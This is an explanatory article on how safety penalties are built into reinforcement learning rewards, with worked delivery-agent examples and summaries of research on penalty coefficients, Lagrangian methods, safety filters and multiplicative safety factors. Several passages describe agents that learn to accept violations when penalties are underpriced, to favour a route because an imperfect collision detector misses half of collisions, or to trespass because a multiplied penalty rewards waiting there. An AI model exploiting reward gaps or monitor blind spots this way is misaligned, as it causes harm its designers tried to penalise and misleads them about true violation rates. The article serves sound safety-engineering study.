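# How safety penalties are built into reinforcement learning rewards, and what agents learn from them

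## How a penalty in the reward changes what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, called the reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. The agent is not shown the right action, but it receives a reward after each action it tries and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Engineers train game players, robot controllers, driving software and language models this way. In most of these jobs, an agent can collect more reward by doing some harm. For example, a factory robot saves time if it swings its arm through the space where a person is standing. A common remedy is to lower the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe, hoping that it will learn to do something else. Whether it does depends on arithmetic that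 is easy to get wrong and takes a few terms to explain.

### Rewards, returns and violations

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the situation it perceives (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Training changes this rule, which may be a lookup table or a large neural network. The rule may also be partly random, in which case it gives each action a probability.

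Many tasks break up into episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze, after which the environment resets and the next attempt starts afresh. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and the agent learns to make the average return as high as it can. Later rewards often count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

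Discounting shrinks later penalties just as it shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 on the tenth step lowers the return from the first step by only about 39. If the agent's first action made a crash on the tenth step inevitable, the crash penalty counts for well under half its full size in the value of that action.

The task reward is the reward for doing the job, before any safety penalty is subtracted. A violation is an action or state that the designer declares unsafe and that a detector can register. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks in which violations include touching a hazard, pushing one out of place, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit.

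The cost is the number attached to a violation, and it can be fixed or graded. For the comparison agents in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any step that ends outside the safe region has a cost of 1, however far outside. In the penalty formula in *FAITH* (2026), the cost is zero up to a safety limit and grows with the distance beyond it.

The designer then has to combine the cost with the task reward. A subtractive penalty takes it off:

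penalised reward = task reward − λ × cost

Here λ is the penalty coefficient, which sets how much one unit of cost takes off the reward. A multiplicative penalty scales the task reward instead:

penalised reward = task reward × safety factor

The safety factor runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violation. Published designs often depart from these two forms. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), designers typically subtract a constant when the agent breaks a constraint, but some drop the task reward at that step and give only the negative constant. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) combines the forms by scaling down a positive task reward as a learned estimate of danger rises, and substituting a flat negative reward if the agent enters an unsafe state.

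### A penalty sets a price

Whichever form of penalty the designer picks, the agent receives what Sutton and Barto call "a single number" at each step. A reward of 12 minus a penalty of 5 for a violation has the same effect on learning as a reward of 7 with no penalty. Nothing in the number marks the act as forbidden. The penalty only lowers the reward for the act, so an agent that maximises its return will still commit the violation whenever the act adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts.

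In one of the textbook's examples, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each empty drink can it collects. If its battery runs flat, someone has to rescue it and it receives −3, which cancels the reward from three cans. If the battery seldom fails and cans are plentiful, the best policy is to keep searching on a low battery and accept an occasional rescue. That may be fine if the designer considers rescues a nuisance, but if they are unacceptable, the penalty is too small.

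OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of simulated environments for safety research, gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, driving recklessly can earn more than driving carefully. OpenAI says it had already seen this happen in training.

### Three routes for a delivery agent

The trade-offs are easy to compute in a small invented example, where a delivery agent repeats the same trip and chooses one of three routes each time. Each trip is an episode with a single decision, so discounting has no effect and the return is simply the reward for the trip.

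| Route | Task reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | None |
| Shortcut | 10 | One minor violation (trespass) on every trip |
| Fast route | 12 | A severe violation (collision) on 5% of trips |

The agent earns 12 on the fast route whether or not it collides. With no penalty in the reward, 12 is more than 10 or 6, so the agent takes the fast route and hits something about once in twenty trips.

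Suppose the designer now subtracts 20 for each collision. The agent collides on only one fast-route trip in twenty, so the average deduction is 1. The fast route's value drops from 12 to 11, which is still the highest, and the agent collides as often as before. A penalty of 60 lowers the fast route's value to 9, and the agent switches to the shortcut, where it trespasses on every trip because the reward includes no penalty for trespassing. The safe route, presumably the one the designer wanted, still has the lowest value.

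With three routes and known odds, this can be worked out by hand. In real tasks, the designer rarely knows how often a policy will collide or how much reward the highest-scoring reckless policy would get. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei make it a main objection to fixed penalties that a designer who knows the required level of safety cannot convert it into the right trade-off and check the answer before training. *Position* (2025), a paper about deep learning in general, argues similarly that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs one quantity against others that may come in different units, and that a poor choice of coefficient leaves the algorithm solving a different problem from the one the designer intended.

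Both papers favour constraints, where the designer states an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm has to meet it. This improves what people have to decide, because a regulator or a customer can argue about a collision rate but not about a λ of 60. In the version that OpenAI describes, however, the agent still receives a penalty for each collision, and the penalty rises or falls during training until the collision rate is acceptable.

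A large enough penalty can also act as a ban on unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves that, under stated assumptions, such a penalty gives every unsafe action a lower value than any safe one. The proof concerns the actions' true values, which an agent still has to learn from experience and may not learn.

### Why a trained agent still commits violations

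If the delivery agent still takes the fast route after training with a collision penalty, raising the penalty may be the wrong fix, because the same behaviour can come from the reward, the learning or the detector.

The reward may have made the violation worthwhile. With a penalty of 20, the fast route is worth 11, more than either alternative, so an agent that takes it has correctly learned what the reward favors. More training will only make it take that route more consistently, and the right fix is a larger penalty. *ROSARL* (2023) includes a case of this kind, in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava and the researchers vary the penalty for stepping in it from 0 to −5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and episodes ended early in the lava.

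At a fine of 60, the fast route is worth 9 and the shortcut 10, so an agent that still takes the fast route has failed to learn the better policy. This can happen by chance. The probability of driving the fast route twenty times without a collision is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An agent whose training stopped after such a run would value the route at 12 and keep using it. Severe violations are often rare, which gives an agent few chances to learn how much they reduce its reward.

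Raising the penalty can make this kind of failure worse. In the lava grid, the agent took longer to settle on a policy when penalties were large, and Ray and colleagues warn that an agent may learn nothing at all if the penalty is too severe. *FAITH* partly explains this by noting that safety and task performance compete in the same training process. When they require opposite changes to the policy, a gain in safety can undo progress on the task.

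To learn, an agent must sometimes try actions that do not look best, and some of these will be violations that its reward discourages. Sutton and Barto show this with a grid that has a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. They trained two algorithms that both explored by acting at random one time in ten. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, found the shortest path, right along the edge, and occasionally fell off because of a random step. Sarsa, which accounts for the agent's random steps in its estimates, learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training. The size of the penalty doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same for both. If the designer gradually reduces the randomness, both algorithms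 end up on the short path.

The same caveat appears in work on language models. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a model for emotional support conversations, with a penalty for any response outside a set of safety strategies when the user is at high risk. In theory, the probability of a safe response approaches 1 as the penalty grows without limit. The researchers decline to call this a guarantee, because real penalties are finite and their training method explores at random. After training, 90.8% of high-risk samples showed an advantage for the safe strategies, while nearly one in ten did not.

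Lastly, the detector may have missed the violation, in which case the agent gets no penalty. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses an explicit monitor, which checks the agent's behaviour against a written formula. Once the agent breaks the formula, the monitor gives it a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode. A self-driving car that runs a red light can then no longer get a positive return. But if the monitor misses the violation, the car keeps getting its ordinary rewards.

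A partial sensor failure is enough to change what the agent learns. Suppose the delivery agent's collision sensor registers only half of all collisions. The penalty of 60 then takes off 1.5 on average instead of 3, so the fast route averages 10.5 and is again the best of the three. The agent learns to choose it from the rewards it receives, without any intent to exploit the sensor. The designer sees a collision rate of 2.5% in the logs when the true rate is 5%. Even a perfect sensor doesn't help with an unsafe act that nobody thought to list. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written safety specifications can fail by leaving some unsafe behaviour unpenalised, which is how the delivery agent came to trespass.

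A designer can often separate these cases by scoring a known safer policy under the same penalised reward. If the safer policy scores higher than the trained agent, the problem is in the learning. If it scores lower, the reward computed from the detector's output favours the violation, and the designer can then check the detector's log against an independent record of what happened.

### The order of the designer's choices

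The designer first chooses the form of the penalty, because a deduction and a safety factor respond differently when the task reward changes. The size comes next, and reasonable starting values can differ widely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* includes comparison agents with λ = 1 and others with λ = 1000. The designer then checks clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range and so can shrink the chosen penalty before the agent learns from it. Severity weights set how heavily one kind of violation is penalised relative to another. In the delivery example, they determine whether an agent deterred from the fast route takes the shortcut or the safe route. Tests come last, although the simplest one, working out on paper which route earns the most under the finished reward, needs no training.

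## Subtracting a penalty from the task reward

In symbols, a subtractive penalty changes the task reward r at each step to

r′ = r − λc

where c is the cost and λ the penalty coefficient. Only the product λc affects learning, so a coefficient of 10 on a cost of 2 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 on a cost of 20.

### When a violation is worthwhile

Deductions add up over an episode just as rewards do. If a policy collects an average task reward of R per episode and runs up an average cost of C, its average penalised return is R − λC. (With discounting, R and C are discounted sums and the rest of the argument is the same.) A risky policy then beats a safe one if

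R(risky) − λC(risky) > R(safe) − λC(safe)

which rearranges to

R(risky) − R(safe) > λ × [C(risky) − C(safe)]

A violation is worthwhile when the extra task reward exceeds λ times the extra expected cost. The break-even penalty is the value of λ at which the two are equal.

Suppose the designer of the delivery agent subtracts 5 for each trespass and 140 for each collision.

| Route | Task reward | Average deduction per trip | Value | Break-even penalty |
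|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | 0 | 6 | None |
| Shortcut | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 per trespass |
| Fast route | 12 | 0.05 × 140 = 7 | 5 | 120 per collision |

The agent takes the safe route by a margin of 1. The shortcut brings 4 more than the safe route and involves trespassing on every trip, so any penalty above 4 rules it out. The fast route brings 6 more, but the agent collides on only one trip in twenty, so the penalty for each collision has to exceed 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120. That is thirty times the break-even penalty for trespassing. The ratio depends only on how much reward each route adds and how often the violation happens, not on how much worse a collision is.

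Both penalties have to be above their break-even points. With a trespass penalty of 3, the shortcut is worth 7 and the agent takes it, however large the collision penalty is.

The break-even points also depend on the scale of the task rewards. Adding a bonus of 10 to every route doesn't move them, because the gaps between routes stay the same. Doubling all the task rewards doubles the gaps, and the old penalties are then too small. With those penalties, the fast route is worth 24 − 7 = 17, the shortcut 15 and the safe route 12. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that if all task rewards grow by some factor, λ has to grow by the same factor to keep the same best policy. When they multiplied or divided the rewards in Safety Gym tasks by ten, training went very differently until they rescaled the cost's influence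 on each update to match the reward's.

The agent's own skill can also change, which is less obvious. Suppose the agent gets better at driving fast, and its collision rate on the fast route drops from 5% to 4%. The average deduction falls to 5.6, so the fast route is now worth 6.4 and the agent switches to it. The agent never collided when it always took the safe route, but its better driving has now led it to collide on 4% of trips, with the formula working as written.

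### What counts as one unit of cost

In the examples so far, the penalty is deducted once per violation. Many designs instead deduct a penalty at every time step the agent spends in an unsafe state. *Safety Filtering While Training* has a simulated drone follow a figure-eight path for five seconds, with 50 control steps per second. The drone can earn at most 1 per step, and in the baseline runs it loses a constant β on every step where it breaks a limit on position, speed, tilt or rotation.

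Under this rule, the penalty depends on how long a violation lasts, regardless of its severity. If the drone drifts slightly outside its permitted area for two seconds, that counts as 100 unsafe steps, and at β = 0.1 the penalty is 10. If it tilts far past its limit for a tenth of a second, that counts as five unsafe steps and the penalty is 0.5, although the tilt may be more likely to end in a crash.

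The same thing can undo the delivery penalties. Suppose the agent acts once a second, crossing the private land takes 40 seconds, and a collision lasts one second. Subtracting 5 for every unsafe second then penalizes a crossing 40 times as much as a collision, though the designer may think it treats the two violations alike. The shortcut loses 200 per trip and is worth −190, while the fast route loses 0.25 on average and is worth 11.75, so the agent takes the fast route.

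Penalizing the agent once per event fixes this, but after it has stepped onto the private land, it has no reason to leave quickly because staying adds no further penalty. A designer who wants to discourage both entering and staying can apply a fixed penalty on entry and a small penalty per second afterwards. The effect of a per-step penalty also depends on how often the controller acts. If it goes from 50 steps a second to 25, the penalty for each unsafe second halves. This does no harm if the task reward is also given at every step, since that halves too, but if the task reward is given only on delivery, the penalty becomes weaker relative to it.

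There is a further option when the system includes a safety filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. No violation occurs, or very few do, so there is little to penalise in the ordinary way. The designer can penalise the size of the correction instead:

r′ = r − α × (distance between proposed and corrected action)²

Here α serves the same purpose as λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps. A filter maps many different unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they all lead to the same next state and the same reward. Suppose a filter cuts every speed above 30 km/h to 30. An agent that requests 60, 80 or 100 gets the same reward each time, so it can't learn from the reward that 60 was closer to acceptable. With the squared penalty, the three requests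 reduce the reward by 900α, 2,500α and 4,900α, so the agent can improve step by step.

The effect of correction penalties varies by task. Using the A2C algorithm, which learns a partly random policy, Markgraf and colleagues found that the penalties clearly improved the return on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a quadrotor, and helped slightly with managing a building's energy use. The penalties made results slightly worse in a navigation task, where the best safe path runs right beside the obstacles and an agent penalized for corrections will tend to keep its distance. The researchers themselves point to the difficulty of weighing task performance against safety in that task, and to how well A2C already did on it without a penalty.

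In drone experiments, *Safety Filtering While Training* tried a correction penalty with α set to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The filter was always running, and each training episode started from a safe state. At every α, between 0.22% and 0.23% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67% to 83% in the runs without these measures. The penalty can't be the reason for that improvement, since changing it a thousandfold made almost no difference.

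The penalty's effect appeared when the researchers switched the filter off after training. Agents trained with α at 0.1 or 1 had average returns of 11 and 31 out of a possible 250, because they had come to depend on being corrected. With α at 10 or 100, the returns were 211 and 202, about the same as with the filter on. But all the agents still broke limits without the filter. A correction penalty can therefore make an agent rely less on its filter, but it doesn't justify removing the filter.

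### Letting the algorithm set λ

All of these designs require someone to pick a coefficient. Constrained reinforcement learning, the alternative that Ray and colleagues favour, replaces it with a limit d on the average cost per episode:

maximise R, subject to C ≤ d

The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which takes its name from a standard technique for optimisation with constraints. The algorithm trains the agent for a while with the current λ, measures the average cost and then adjusts:

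new λ = old λ + η × (C − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the agent is over the limit and falls when it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* walks through one such algorithm, in which the agent still trains on the reward r − λc. The break-even rule still applies at every moment, using the current value of λ. The algorithm now chooses that value, which can matter a good deal. In the walk-through's example, a simulated two-legged robot has a limit on its average motor torque. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and stood still. When the algorithm adjusted λ, the robot walked and kept to the limit.

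### Why λ oscillates

The adjustment often overshoots. Suppose the delivery company will accept collisions on 2% of trips. The trespass penalty stays at 5, so the shortcut is still not worth taking, and λ is now the penalty for one collision. It starts at 5, with η = 1,000.

The fast route is far better at first, so the agent takes it and collides on 5% of trips. This is 0.03 over the limit, so λ rises by 30 after each round of training, to 35, 65, 95 and then 125. Only the last of these is above the break-even point of 120, so the agent drives the fast route for four rounds before the penalty changes its choice. At 125 it switches to the safe route and stops colliding. This puts it 0.02 under the limit, so λ drops by 20 to 105, and the agent goes back to the fast route. λ then moves to 135, 115, 145, 125 and back to 105, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

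In each cycle of five rounds, the agent takes the fast route in two and the safe route in three, so its average collision rate over training settles at exactly 2%, which meets the limit. But in any single round the agent is either well over the limit or more cautious than it needs to be, and the policy it has when training stops is the one that is deployed.

A real agent changes its policy gradually, so the swings are smoother, but they have the same cause. Stooke and colleagues trace them to the update rule, which adds up past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control and know that it responds with a delay. As long as the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling quickly. It peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, which is when the agent least needs a larger penalty. The researchers saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety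 Gym tasks they tried.

A larger η shortened the swings in their experiments, but past a certain point it also reduced the task return, because λ jumped between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. Adding two terms worked better. The first is proportional to the current excess, so the penalty starts to fall as soon as the cost does. It damped most of the oscillation over a wide range of settings while keeping returns high. The second responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, which prevented overshoot. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to constrained training of neural networks in general. They report that a controller with a proportional term solves the problem, but that momentum, a common way of smoothing updates, doesn't.

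In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) still describe agents that behave unsafely when λ is small and too cautiously when it is large. They add a correction to λ only while the estimated cost is above the limit. The correction is stronger where changing the policy has little effect on the cost, and weaker where a small change could overshoot. It vanishes once the agent is within the limit, so it does not change the solution of the constrained problem.

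Some delay is hard to avoid. Proofs that the Lagrangian method eventually finds a good policy assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. In a simulator these policies only use up computing time, but a robot learning on real hardware has collisions.

### When a fixed λ gives the right answer

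Could the designer skip the adjustment and use the value of λ that the algorithm is searching for? With a limit of 2%, the delivery agent does best by taking the fast route on 40% of trips and the safe one on 60%. It then collides on 0.4 × 5% = 2% of trips and earns an average task reward of 8.4.

No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. The agent should always take the fast route if λ is below 120 and always take the safe route if it is above 120. At exactly 120, both routes are worth 6, so every mixture is equally good. The 40% mixture is then optimal, but so is taking the fast route every time and colliding on 5% of trips.

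Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show this in an even smaller case. An agent can either stay where it is for no reward or collect a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer tolerates a small risk of failure, and the best policy within that tolerance takes the reward with 10% probability. This policy is optimal only if the penalty is exactly 10, and then every other probability from 0 to 100% is equally good. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool when the designer allows some risk. The result is consistent with the theory behind the Lagrangian method, which guarantees only that at least one of the best policies under the right λ also solves the constrained problem.

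Penalties work much better if the limit is zero. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in this case, the best policies under any penalty above some finite threshold are both safe and as good at the task as safety allows. In the delivery example, the threshold for collisions is 120, and a penalty of 10,000 leads to the same route as one of 121. Once the penalty makes every unsafe option worse than every safe one, raising it further doesn't change the best policies, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

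The proof assumes a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that the agent can avoid failure permanently from the starting state, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a known number of steps, T. The threshold includes a factor of 1/γᵀ to offset the discounting of a penalty that comes T steps after the mistake. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, this factor is about 194. An agent that heavily discounts the future may therefore need a very large penalty to avoid a slow failure.

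The researchers expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. A penalty far above the threshold does no harm in theory, but very large penalties can hamper learning, as they did in the lava grid.

A penalty can eliminate collisions while the delivery agent keeps delivering only if at least one route is perfectly safe. If it hits something on even 0.1% of its safe-route trips, a penalty above 6 ÷ 0.001 = 6,000 makes every route worth less than staying in the depot.

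### What averages leave out

The penalised return R − λC depends on the violations only through their average cost. Suppose two delivery agents earn the same task reward, but one trespasses once every day and the other trespasses ten times every tenth day and never in between. Both average one trespass a day, so their penalised returns are identical for every value of λ. The Lagrangian method doesn't distinguish between them either, because its limit applies to the same average.

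Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures in a randomly generated world. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking a rule was meant to raise the score:

- In No Killing, the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
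- In Sustainability, every unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

The last of these turned out to be no test at all, because an agent with no penalty hardly ever broke the rule.

They compared four training methods. In the first, the agent lost 10 points of reward for each step with a violation, and some versions also ended the episode at the first or fourth violation. The second multiplied this penalty by a weight from 0.1 to 10 and did not end episodes early. The third was the Lagrangian method, with limits ranging from an average of half a violation per episode to four.

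The fourth method judges each episode by its own total of violations. The designer sets a budget, say one violation. An episode within budget keeps its task return, minus a small penalty for each violation. A second violation multiplies the whole episode's return by a number close to zero. A good episode can't make up for a bad one, because the bad one's return is reduced before the returns are averaged.

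The researchers trained 183 agents, each for a billion steps, with three random seeds per setting. They then tested all the agents in the same version of the game, without penalties or early endings, and counted every violation in roughly 2,400 episodes per setting.

The methods were indistinguishable when compared on average return and average violations. In No Killing, the agent with no penalty had a mean return of about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Fixed penalties, heavy weights and the per-episode rule could each bring violations close to zero, but this reduced the return to about 31 or 32. On a plot of return against violations, the Lagrangian agents fell on the same curve, or frontier, as the others. Singh and colleagues had expected this because some fixed weighting can reach any point on the best possible curve of averages. A method that seemed to beat the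 curve would therefore suggest that the comparison agents were badly tuned.

To compare individual episodes, they picked agents with similar returns in No Killing:

| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
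| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Averages hiding bad episodes explain only part of the large gap between the first row and the last. The percentages imply that the agent with the fixed weight made about 0.9 kills per episode, against fewer than 0.6 for the agent with the budget, so some of its bad episodes came simply from killing more. The break-even rule predicts this, because a weight of 0.1 reduces the penalty from 10 to 1, while a kill added about 2.5 to the return. The agent with the budget avoided a second kill, but it also lost only 1 for its first, which explains why it killed in more than half of its episodes.

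The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, because it averaged about 0.5 kills per episode, close to the average of the agent with the budget. It went over one kill in 1.3% of episodes, against 0.4% for the agent with the budget. The difference is real but small, and it comes from three seeds in one game. Which agent does better also depends on the target. The agent with the budget averaged about 0.56 kills per episode, so it fails an average limit of 0.5, but it is the better of the two if the rule is no more than one kill in any episode.

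In Sustainability, the per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent with the nearest return. This much larger gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because one training run collapsed. The per-episode agent also had little reason to use its violation budget, since the penalty for a violation was about as large as the gain from it.

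Singh and colleagues also checked whether the per-episode agents did better only because they had more information. An agent needs to know how many violations it has already committed to follow a budget, so the researchers had included a running count in its observations. When they gave the same count to agents trained with ordinary weighted penalties, those agents' worst episodes were about as bad as without it, so the extra information didn't help unless the reward gave the agent a reason to use it.

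A designer can keep the subtractive formula and still target bad episodes by redefining the cost. If c is 1 at the second violation in an episode and 0 at every other step, the average cost per episode is the share of episodes with more than one violation, and λ sets the penalty for each such episode. The agent again needs to observe its violation count, because otherwise it can't behave differently after the first violation.

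This extra work is worthwhile only when good episodes can't make up for bad ones, such as when the agent kills a creature. With a power budget, an hour of low use offsets an hour of high use, and Singh and colleagues recommend the simpler methods that work on averages for limits of that kind.

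## Multiplying the task reward by a safety factor

If the designer lists several kinds of violation, a multiplicative penalty uses one safety factor f for each:

r′ = r × f₁ × f₂ × …

OpenAI has multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score to compute rewards for language models. Each factor reduces the reward proportionally, so a factor of 0.7 cuts it by 30%.

### A violation costs a share of the reward

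Suppose the designer of the delivery agent replaces the subtracted penalties with a factor of 0.7 for trespassing and 0 for a collision. The agent then earns no reward for a trip with a collision.

| Route | Task reward | Average safety factor | Value | Value if all task rewards double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 14 |
| Fast route | 12 | 0.95 | 11.4 | 22.8 |

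The agent takes the fast route and collides on one trip in twenty. The harshest possible factor, zero, removes at most the 12 that the trip would have earned, which is less than the break-even collision penalty of 120.

If a violation with factor f happens on a share p of trips, the average factor is 1 − p(1 − f), and the risky route beats the safe one when

R(risky) × [1 − p(1 − f)] > R(safe)

With f = 0, the fast route beats the safe route at any collision risk below 1 − 6/12 = 50%. (Above about 42%, the agent would switch to the shortcut, which is worth 7.) With a subtracted penalty of 140, the limit was 6/140, or about 4.3%. The designer can rule out the shortcut by setting the trespass factor below 0.6, but no factor between 0 and 1 will keep this agent off the fast route at a 5% risk. A designer who wants no collisions, however much task reward is lost, has to use another method, such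 as ranking the avoidance of violations ahead of reward.

In exchange, the designer no longer has to worry about the scale of the task reward. Doubling all the task rewards made the agent with subtractive penalties switch to the fast route, but with a multiplicative safety factor it doubles the value of every route, so their ranking stays the same.

Adding a constant has the opposite effect. If penalties are subtracted, a bonus of 110 on every route doesn't change the agent's choice. If rewards are multiplied by safety factors, the safe route is now worth 116, the fast route 0.95 × 122 = 115.9 and the shortcut 84. The agent takes the safe route because the bonus has increased the reward it can lose in a collision. A designer who uses factors therefore has to decide what a reward of zero means, which matters much less with subtraction.

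Which behaviour is better depends on the harm. A collision injures someone just as badly whether the parcel is worth 12 or 24, which is a reason to use a fixed deduction. A factor makes more sense when the harm spoils the job itself, as when a parcel arrives damaged.

### Where multiplication breaks down

Multiplying by a factor below 1 lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. Suppose the designer gives the delivery agent a reward of −1 per second to discourage delay, and multiplies each second's reward by 0 while the agent is on private land. Crossing the land takes 40 seconds, which would normally add −40 to the agent's total reward. With the factor, it adds 0. Private land is now the only place where the agent can wait without a penalty, so it does best to trespass for as long as it can, which is the behaviour the designer meant to penalise.

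Multiplication also penalizes each later violation less than the one before. If each collision multiplies a total reward of 1 by 0.6, the total drops to 0.6, then 0.36, then 0.216. The first collision reduces the reward by 0.4, the second by 0.24 and the third by 0.144, although the third does as much damage as the first. If the factor is 0, the first violation removes the entire reward, and the agent can then trespass and collide for the rest of the trip without further penalty.

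A safety factor has no effect while the task reward is 0. Early in training, a delivery agent may not yet be able to deliver anything, so its reward is 0 whether or not it collides with something. It can't learn from the reward to avoid collisions until it starts earning task reward. A subtractive penalty still applies when the task reward is 0, but it can cause a worse problem if it discourages the agent from trying to make deliveries.

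### Repairs for negative rewards

The simplest fix is to keep the reward from going negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), a paper on agile movement in legged robots, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 at every time step and replaces any negative total with zero, so violations can reduce the reward only as far as zero. The drawback is that a slightly bad step and a very bad one can both receive zero, and the agent then can't tell them apart.

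Another approach is to treat positive and negative rewards differently. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* does this with a learned estimate D of the danger ahead, roughly the discounted probability of a future violation:

r′ = (1 − λD) × r, if r is zero or more

r′ = λD × r, if r is negative

Here λ sets how strongly the danger estimate D counts. With λ = 1 and D = 0.8, a reward of 2 becomes 0.4 and a reward of −2 becomes −1.6. If D falls to 0.1, they become 1.8 and −0.2. More danger now lowers the reward in both cases, as it should.

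However, the rule also turns every negative task reward into 0 when the danger is 0. A safe delivery agent would then lose nothing for delay, so it would have less reason to hurry. Multiplying negative rewards by 1 + λD would avoid this, because a safe agent would still receive the full penalty and a reckless one would receive a larger penalty.

Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran prove that safe actions have higher values than unsafe ones if λ meets a certain condition and the method's flat penalty for entering an unsafe state is large enough. The proof also assumes that the danger is deterministic and that an unavoidable violation occurs within a fixed number of steps.

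The researchers tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, including running under a speed limit and turning an egg in a robotic hand without crushing it. The most informative of the six comparison methods used the flat penalty without scaling. The researchers report that their method had the best return and the lowest failure rate in two tasks. In three others it was much safer at a similar return, and in the remaining two it had a higher return and was nearly the safest. But they tuned a caution setting separately for each task. When they looked more closely at two tasks, slightly less caution reduced violations in one and increased them in the other, so users still have to find the right setting by experiment.

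A third repair moves the zero point. Bührer, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiplicative Value Function for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, apply the factor to the agent's estimate of its future return, which reinforcement learning researchers call a value function. One network estimates the return V as if there were no safety constraints, and another estimates the probability Ψ of a violation. The method combines them like this:

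combined value = (V − V_min) × (1 − Ψ) + V_min

where V_min is the lowest value of V. Subtracting it first ensures that the factor never multiplies a negative number.

Suppose V_min is −20, and a state has a task value of −10 and a 90% chance of a violation. Multiplying −10 by 0.1 would raise the state's value to −1, whereas the formula gives (−10 + 20) × 0.1 − 20 = −19. As the probability of a violation approaches 1, the combined value approaches −20, so a violation can count as badly as the worst outcome in the task, but no worse. The penalty is still capped, as in the delivery example, but at a different level.

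Splitting the estimate also simplifies what each network must learn, since one of them only predicts whether a violation will happen. Bührer and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments and then ran it on a real wheeled robot in a cluttered room without further training. They report faster and more stable learning, but leave a theoretical justification to future work.

### One trip, the whole day or the rest of it

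How much a factor can deter depends on which rewards it multiplies. So far, each delivery trip has been its own episode. Suppose instead that an episode is a day of 30 trips. The designer keeps the collision factor at 0 but lowers the trespass factor to 0.5, which makes the shortcut worth 5, too little to be the best option. The collision factor could multiply the reward for the current trip, for the whole day, or for the current trip and all later trips that day.

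| What a collision multiplies by 0 | Best policy over 30 trips | Days with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for the current trip | Fast route every time | 79% |
| The current reward and all later ones | Safe route for 17 trips, then fast route for 13 | 49% |
| The total for the day | Safe route every time | 0% |

In the middle row, a collision in effect ends the episode, which deters the agent less as the day goes on because it has less reward left to lose. If the rest of the day is worth L, the safe route is worth 6 + L and the fast route 0.95 × (12 + L), and the two are equal when L is 108. Early in the day L is above 108, so the agent takes the safe route. With 13 trips to go, the later ones are worth about 105, and from then on the agent takes the fast route.

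Discounting weakens it further. With γ = 0.9 per trip, the discounted reward from the rest of the day never exceeds 79, so the agent takes the fast route from the first trip.

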